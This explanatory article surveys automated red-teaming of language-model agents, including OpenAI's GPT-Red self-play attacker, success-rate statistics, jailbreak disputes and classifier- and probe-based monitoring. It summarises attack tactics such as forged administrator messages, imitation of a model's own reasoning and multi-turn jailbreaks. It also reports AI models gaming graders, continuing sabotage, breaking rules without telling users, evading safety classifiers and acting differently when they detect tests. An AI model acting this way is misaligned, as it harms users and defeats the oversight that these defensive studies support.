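People cannot write enough attacks to cover everything an agent might read, so developers also use language models as attackers. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One model wrote 500,000 questions for a chatbot, and a classifier marked more than 18,000 of the replies as offensive. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacking model for questions that drew offensive replies. Over 40% of its questions then succeeded, but most were versions of a single question containing the word "invisible".

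Later attacking models also revise each attack based on the target's response and a score. In the email scenario, if the response to a failed attempt shows that the assistant detected the instruction in the message, the attacking model might disguise the instruction better in its next attempt.

Revising a failed attack uses queries more efficiently than making independent attempts, because an attacker that learns from its failures can raise its chance of success with each attempt. Experiments at OpenAI confirmed that revised attacks succeeded more often than independent ones for the same number of queries, especially when that number was large.

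In 2024, OpenAI noted that automated attackers still tended either to repeat known tactics or to invent new ones that didn't work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that prompt injection is hard to grade, because an attacker may want an agent to do almost anything, from leaking a password to replying in the wrong language. No single grader can recognise every success, so OpenAI's researchers had a language model think up many goals and generated a separate reward for each.

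By December 2025, OpenAI was testing the agent in its Atlas browser with attackers trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the aim as finding and patching working attacks before criminals use them.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's largest effort of this kind is GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks collected from people and simpler programs are too few for training, because a model quickly learns to resist their patterns but stays vulnerable to others. They intended GPT-Red to supply harder and more varied attacks in unlimited numbers.

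It learned through self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models train against each other. Each round has six steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as fixing code or searching the web, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses what GPT-Red may change, usually a single tool response, and sets a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
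4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program puts the final attack into the task and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing its task.
6. The program updates both models, and a new round begins.

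In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current tactic and recovered when the attacker found another. Early in training, the attacker used simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later, it produced text that resembled the defender's own reasoning, which some defenders then followed as if they had written it. In one exercise where the defender had to keep a PIN secret, GPT-Red found the number by narrowing the possibilities with repeated queries.

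Attackers facing a single defender often settled on one narrow type of attack, as Perez and colleagues' model had. An early version of the attacker facing nine defenders learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and its attacks on one defender often failed on the others. Attackers also learned to exploit grading mistakes. One defender had instructions not to use special symbols, so the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the reply as a violation.

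Training started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest published training run devoted to safety.

Wallace and colleagues then compared GPT-Red with people on an internal copy of Dziemian and colleagues' contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post announcing the model, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, none of which had appeared in its training, and people succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red did better partly because it could test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and considerably better when it could query it. People also had less time to attack GPT-5.1 than most of the other models, because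 the contest added it only for the last wave. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

A live test used Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy, a product of the company Andon Labs, talks to customers in the messaging service Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It had three goals:

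- cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest price allowed
- order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents
- cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine. It forged details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weakness and said that new safeguards were being tested. Most outside attackers would not have a simulation that matched the real agent so closely, but the test showed that attacks developed in simulation can work on a running business.

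In another test, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios. GPT-5.5 with the same tools but without GPT-Red's training did about as well on the easy scenarios, but on the harder ones it stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued.

### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. To test whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks it had not been trained on, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also excluded whole datasets and every coding-agent task from this training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 in each test.

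| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest, rerun | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the contest's scenarios | below 4% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| Imitations of the model's own reasoning | 4.1%, down from 94.8% for GPT-5.1 |
| Strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks kept out of training | from 11% to just under 50% |

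In the last row, GPT-5.6 resisted most attacks of kinds it had not trained on, but in the worst case nearly half still succeeded. Some of these successes may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues warn that noise in the tests can keep any model from a perfect score. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

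KataGo's defences stopped known attacks but failed against newly trained attackers, which is a reason for caution about GPT-Red's low success rates against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so those rates do not show how GPT-5.6 would do against an attacker trained on it.

The gains also seem specific to prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, conversations with several turns and attacks through images. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests of the models without their surrounding safeguards, GPT-5.6 did about as well as GPT-5.5.

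### 700,000 hours of searching for jailbreaks

OpenAI ran a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and its safeguards. The search combined optimisation, reinforcement learning and repeated trial and error, and used computing power equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 GPU for over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years.

OpenAI judged jailbreaks by how many tasks an attacker could solve with them on CyberGym, a set of multi-step cybersecurity problems. A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards but confuses the model would score badly. The best jailbreak the search found barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the attacker solved 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack solved none.

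This fixed the vulnerability to one attack, but UK AISI's testers, who had inside information about the safeguards, found other universal jailbreaks in only hours. Even a very large automated search therefore did not replace skilled people.

### Audits without an attacker

Some automated tests look for unwanted behaviour when nobody is attacking the model. They give it a realistic simulated task and check whether it cheats, deceives or exceeds its authority. UK AISI had GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, work as an AI safety researcher and found no confirmed case of sabotage. When testers started it partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, usually without telling the user. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43%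 for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have noticed the tests less often, or only mentioned them less. These tests can find problems that an attack would not reveal. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### What the law and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. This duty, set out in Article 55, applies to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duty took effect have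 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour or output by exploiting their weaknesses. It lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate. It does not explicitly require red teaming, but a provider would struggle to show that a system withstands attacks without trying some. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

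In the United States, NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A red team can use these categories to write its threat model, and two teams that use them can tell whether they tested the same thing. Neither the taxonomy nor the AI Act specifies how many attacks a tester must try or what success rate is acceptable.

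## What a red-team result does and does not show

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong prompt injection from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

### Repeated attempts

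If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 4.7%, that gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower because some targets are much harder than others, and extra attempts on a hard target often all fail.

A simple model reproduces the figures. Suppose that attacks never work on 37% of the targets and work 7.5% of the time on the rest. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Other mixtures would fit nearly as well, and these figures cannot show whether the last 37% of targets are safe or would fail after a thousand attempts.

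Other models show the same gap. The table's last column assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. The Opus 4.6 figures, from VentureBeat, are for an agent that operates a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The figures for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
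|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 appear to come from different tests, so the drop between them does not directly measure progress. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark after Claude models had reached or nearly reached the best possible score on it. The newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. Contest participants wrote these attacks before Opus 5 existed, so the 2.0% applies to an attacker who reuses existing attacks without adapting them to Opus 5.

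Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts in each scenario. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. All of these roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, so the success rate there was about 7.5%. In coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. Shade had been trained on earlier models for the coding test, so an attacker trained on Opus 5 might do better.

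The attacker's goal determines whether the rate per attempt or per scenario matters more. Someone who sends the same malicious email to 10,000 people needs only a few agents to obey it, and even a success rate of 0.2% per attempt would give about 20 victims. An attacker who wants one company's files can keep revising an attack on that company's agent, so the rate after many attempts matters more. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

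### What zero failures can rule out

None of the attacks in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Opus 5 with its two extra defences on. If the true chance of failure in each scenario is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent scenarios is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 129 scenarios, the limit is 2.3%.

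Attackers had ten attempts in each scenario, but those attempts shared a website, a task and a goal, and the computer-use results show how strongly success can depend on the scenario. Dividing 3 by all 1,290 attempts, which gives 0.23%, would wrongly treat them as independent. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios would fail, a tester would need about 30,000 independent scenarios without a failure.

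A small remaining risk can matter for an agent that faces many attacks. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, a test of 129 scenarios would still produce no failures 88% of the time. An agent that faced 1,000 such attacks would have a 63% chance of failing at least once.

The rule of three also assumes that later attacks resemble a random sample of the tested ones. An adaptive attacker searches for the rare attack that works, much as a gradient attack finds image perturbations that thousands of random changes miss. Once the attacker finds a web page that works, they can show it to every agent that uses the same model and defences. The failure rate on that page might be close to 100%, even if the average over all possible attacks is tiny. Schneier (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but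 that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to learn more from tests that produce no harmful replies. They estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful reply, which can be far too small to notice in one sample, instead of only recording whether the reply was harmful. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so a developer can measure it on a small set of queries and extrapolate to a larger one.

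Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, and the highest risk rises tenfold with every tenfold increase in queries. A tester who sampled one reply per query would probably see no failures in the 1,000-query test. But among a million queries, the riskiest would produce a harmful reply one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues studied behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method suits accidents and ordinary misuse better than determined attacks, because it assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries.

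### Who attacks, and with what

GPT-5.6 Sol looks very robust in one test and fairly weak in another. It failed on 0.05% of the direct prompt injections written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. In the outside benchmark of indirect injections, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases.

Most of this difference comes from the kind of attack and the number of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's own indirect tests, close to the 3.1% for a single attempt in the outside benchmark. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which would help the model more against GPT-Red than against other attackers.

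The three GPT-5.6 models rank in opposite order in OpenAI's indirect tests and the outside benchmark. In OpenAI's tests, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Luna (2.94%) and Terra (3.32%) than against Sol. In the outside benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts was 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and clearly lower for Sol.

The outside benchmark did not test every company's models under quite the same conditions either. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. This should have favoured its competitors, but the best competing model, Muse Spark, still had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. The Decoder reports 2.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

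Newer OpenAI models have the same gap between direct and indirect attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. It failed nearly 300 times as often on the indirect attacks, which matter more for agents. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures do not cover the two companies' newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the AI4I results below suggest that a successor can be weaker.

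Attacks over several turns can also succeed where single messages fail. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, tested GPT-5.2, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could use several turns. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, is by the company's account the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so anyone relying on the others would have seen a perfect record. PromptArmor, an AI security company, benefits from finding weaknesses, and developers benefit from low success rates, so both have a reason to choose tests that suit them.

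### Three Claude models under the same attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study done at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), compared three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacks started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. In each attack, a language model without safety restrictions tried to get the target model to comply with a request.

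Franco used four kinds of attack. Tree search tries several rewordings, keeps the most promising and builds on them. A second method revises one prompt after each refusal. Persuasion reframes the request once, for example as professional research, without using the target's reply. Static disguises apply a fixed trick, such as encoding the request or splitting it up. Franco used only tree search and persuasion on Fable 5.1.

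A scoring model first flagged replies that seemed harmful. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed the flagged replies, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four rated the reply harmful. In attacks on Opus 4.8 using the method that revises a single prompt, the judges upheld only 15.5% of the flagged replies, so the first scorer alone would have given a rate more than six times as high. Across all flagged replies, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% harmful. The panel did not review replies that the scorer had missed, so the true rates could be higher.

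| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search succeeded | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion succeeded | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Static disguises succeeded | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The success rates for tree search and static disguises have different denominators. In tree search, one attempt is a whole search on one request, which may involve many prompts, while static disguises count each request six times, once for each disguise. Even if each of the 80 successful disguises against Opus 4.8 had involved a different request, only about 1% of the requests would have succeeded. Static disguises are therefore weak against these models whether success is measured per attempt or per request.

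The last two rows leave out attempts that got an empty response. Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%, and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. Among answered attempts, tree search worked about equally well against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so Fable 5's advantage against tree search came mostly from answering less often. An empty response still protects people from harm, so the unadjusted rates are the better measure of safety. The adjusted rates help explain where that safety comes from, and much of it might be lost if a developer made Fable 5 answer more often.

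Most successful searches were short. Against Fable 5.1, 364 of 670 succeeded at the first step, and later steps added progressively fewer successes. This again suggests that the requests differ greatly in difficulty, with some succeeding almost at once and others still failing when the search ends.

Fable 5.1 was the newest model and did worst overall. It was weakest on psychological manipulation, where attacks had a combined success rate of 45.6%. On child-safety requests, though, tree search succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The ranking also depends on how many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. If one or two were enough, Opus 4.8 would come last instead. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule.

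The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has a more serious problem. Franco changed the attacking model between rounds, and a better attacker could make an equally robust target look weaker. Qwen3-32B attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, attacked Fable 5.1 some months later. In tree search, the model that scored replies during the attack also changed.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the success rates by a similar factor, whereas the rise was much larger for persuasion than for tree search. This argument is not conclusive, because better writing may help most with persuasion, which allows only one message, while tree search can make up for a poor first draft. Franco also writes that the difference in tree search disappears among answered attempts, but the study's figures are 9.7% and 12.1%. Running the newer attacker against Fable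 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this. Until then, the result is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5, though it is a good reason to test every new version.

### What counts as a break

In June 2026, there was a dispute over whether anyone had successfully attacked Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the model on 9 June with safeguards that pass queries on some risky topics to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to HEAL Security, Anthropic said that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have "liberated" the model.

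According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and said the method involved several AI agents. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. In its view, a real one must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack or a biological weapon. Anthropic said some answers had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

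The two sides were using different definitions. Anthropic said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, which is a jailbreak in the usual sense, at least for the answers that came from Fable 5. Anthropic's argument is better understood as a claim about severity. Anthropic held most of the evidence for that claim, including usage records in which it found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material by getting past the safeguards. An independent expert with the full conversations could have checked whether the answers were harmless.

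A more consequential jailbreak came to light soon afterward. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, and that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This may not be the technique that Pliny used. A persistent attacker could still get past a classifier with a 99% block rate. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed is about 63%.

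A jailbreak's success rate alone doesn't show how dangerous it is. One that produces a working cyberattack in 1% of attempts is far more dangerous than one that produces a rude joke every time. Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how many kinds of request it works on, how easily someone can use it to cause real harm, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity".

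These criteria are sensible, but "no critical jailbreak" is a much weaker claim than "no jailbreak", since a jailbreak could be serious on three of the four criteria and still not count as critical. The first criterion is the easiest to measure. OpenAI measured it by counting how many cybersecurity tasks GPT-5.6 could solve under a jailbreak, and an evaluator could compare such a score with what the attacker could achieve using a search engine or an older model.

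The wording of an answer can hide how harmful it is. Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's answers that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth of them began by refusing or sounding educational, then supplied the requested material. One refused to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Anyone who judged only the opening lines would have counted these answers as refusals.

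### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it would misbehave in 5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of the test scenarios and behaves well in those. The test would then show a failure rate of only 1%.

A test may also overstate the risk if the model recognises it as a test, because a model may be easier to attack when it treats its actions as having no consequences. In the 2025 contest on indirect prompt injection, one participant got agents to follow planted instructions by telling them that they were in a simulation.

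Testers often check whether a model writes that it suspects a test, but the absence of such statements is weak evidence that it doesn't. Anthropic found that Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, but could not explain the change. When its researchers examined the model's internal activity, they found cases in which the model seemed to be aware of a grader without mentioning it. Fewer written suspicions could therefore mean that the tests had become more realistic or that the model had become less likely to mention its suspicions.

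Even real use can look like a test to a model. In one case inside Anthropic, Opus 5 broke an explicit rule about how to fetch web pages and did not tell the user. A tool that translates internal activity into words suggested that the model was speculating about how a grader would see its actions, although this was not a training exercise. Such translations are only suggestive, but they show why testers also need records from ordinary use. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, a rate that excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

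### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed research papers and public cases from industry. They found that red-teaming exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, who took part, the resources available, and what happened afterwards. They accept that red teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but protect little.

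Companies' disclosures partly support the charge. VentureBeat compared what three of them disclosed about prompt injection. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic published attack success rates by setting and number of attempts, with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google said Gemini 3 had "increased resistance" without giving absolute rates. Readers cannot check that claim or tell from it whether the remaining risk is 1% or 50%.

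Even detailed figures come from companies that test their own products. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its evaluations and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems that measure it. It also stopped reporting direct prompt injection, because indirect attacks are the greater threat to businesses. This choice is reasonable but makes results harder to compare from year to year. Some tests have to be replaced because they become too easy. Wallace and colleagues note that OpenAI's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, which was one reason for building GPT-Red.

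Red teams find real flaws, as CAISI's testers did in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-Red did in the agent that runs OpenAI's vending machine. Each success proves that an attack exists, so developers can repair the flaw and check the repair without assuming anything about future attackers.

A test that finds no flaws proves much less than one that finds some, and the criticism is strongest here. UK AISI's testers kept finding universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had worked to block the earlier ones. Fixing the known attacks improved the system but didn't show that few others remained. Feffer and colleagues object to companies citing a clean result as proof of safety. A company gives outsiders something they can test again when it states who attacked, with what access, for how long and against which safeguards.

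## Monitoring deployed systems and limiting the damage

Red teams keep finding new jailbreaks in newly repaired systems, so developers have to assume that some attacks will work after release. Monitors can catch some of these attacks while they happen, and limits on what a system may do can keep the rest from causing serious harm.

A monitor can check incoming requests, the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute), the reply as the model writes it, an agent's actions, and an account's history over days or weeks. A request can look harmless until the model answers it. An agent's reply can look harmless even when its actions are harmful, as when the email assistant hid a deadline from its user. An account's history can reveal dozens of failed attacks even if no single request stands out.

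After an alarm, the system can refuse, pass the request to a weaker model, pause an agent and ask its user, send the conversation to a human reviewer, or suspend the account. The right response depends partly on how often the alarm is wrong, because mistakenly suspending an account over a chemistry question harms the user much more than passing the question to a slightly weaker model.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

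In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained monitors for Anthropic's models from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. The rules cover permitted topics, such as the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden ones, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and replies for each topic. Programs then translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks. The researchers trained two classifiers on the results and a large pool of harmless requests. One reads the user's input, and the other scores the reply after every token, so the system can stop a harmful reply partway through. To cover a new threat, the developer changes the rules and generates new examples.

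Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get their safeguarded prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

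Compared with the model without classifiers, a later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more conversations and cost 23.7% more to run. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to below 5%. The bounty hunters never attacked this version. They spent their thousands of hours of red teaming on an earlier one, which did not have the low refusal rate.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of that gap. They replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It was harder to get past but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, they had a lighter classifier screen the traffic first, so the heavier one examined only about 10% of it. In the final system, the first stage is a probe that reads the model's activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger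 classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

In the table, a high-risk break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk breaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
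| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The system clearly saves a lot of computation, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks of the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort.

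Cunningham and colleagues compare their new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their rebuilt version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new system.

### Reading the model's activity

A probe is a very small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · x + b),

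where x is the list of activations for one token, w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the total into a probability of harm. The model has already computed x in order to write its reply, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

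Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would not raise an alarm. They also found that a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining the two stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers.

Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average.

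Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but can cause false alarms. If each token of a harmless text has a one in a million chance of a misleadingly high score, a text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of raising a false alarm. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise that takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although its training data contained only short prompts.

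This probe made about as few errors overall as a language model prompted to act as the monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error measure treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash decide the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them, and Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against adaptive attackers.

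Agents make monitoring harder because one session can contain a harmful request, a refusal and, much later, real help with an attack. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) therefore split sessions into short chunks and had language models label over a million of them as harmful or safe. They trained a probe on the activations of Reflection's Beam model and gave it a simple memory of earlier tokens. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a separate language model that read the text detected 72.7%. Running the probe on one extra processor reduced the system's output by 0.6%.

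They set the probe to flag up to 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. When they replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. This was a static test, since the attackers had not faced the probe. They also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply, which helps only if the system holds the text back until then.

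### Why most alarms are false

Like input classifiers, monitors raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare, and checking them all takes a lot of work on a large service. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and its monitor detects 95% of the malicious requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only 0.9% are correct. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 840 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time reviewers. Suspending every flagged account would punish about 100 innocent users for each attacker.

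A second, slower classifier can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirms 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half of the alarms are then real, but the service misses ten malicious requests instead of five. This calculation assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If both misclassify security homework as an attack, the second dismisses fewer of the false alarms.

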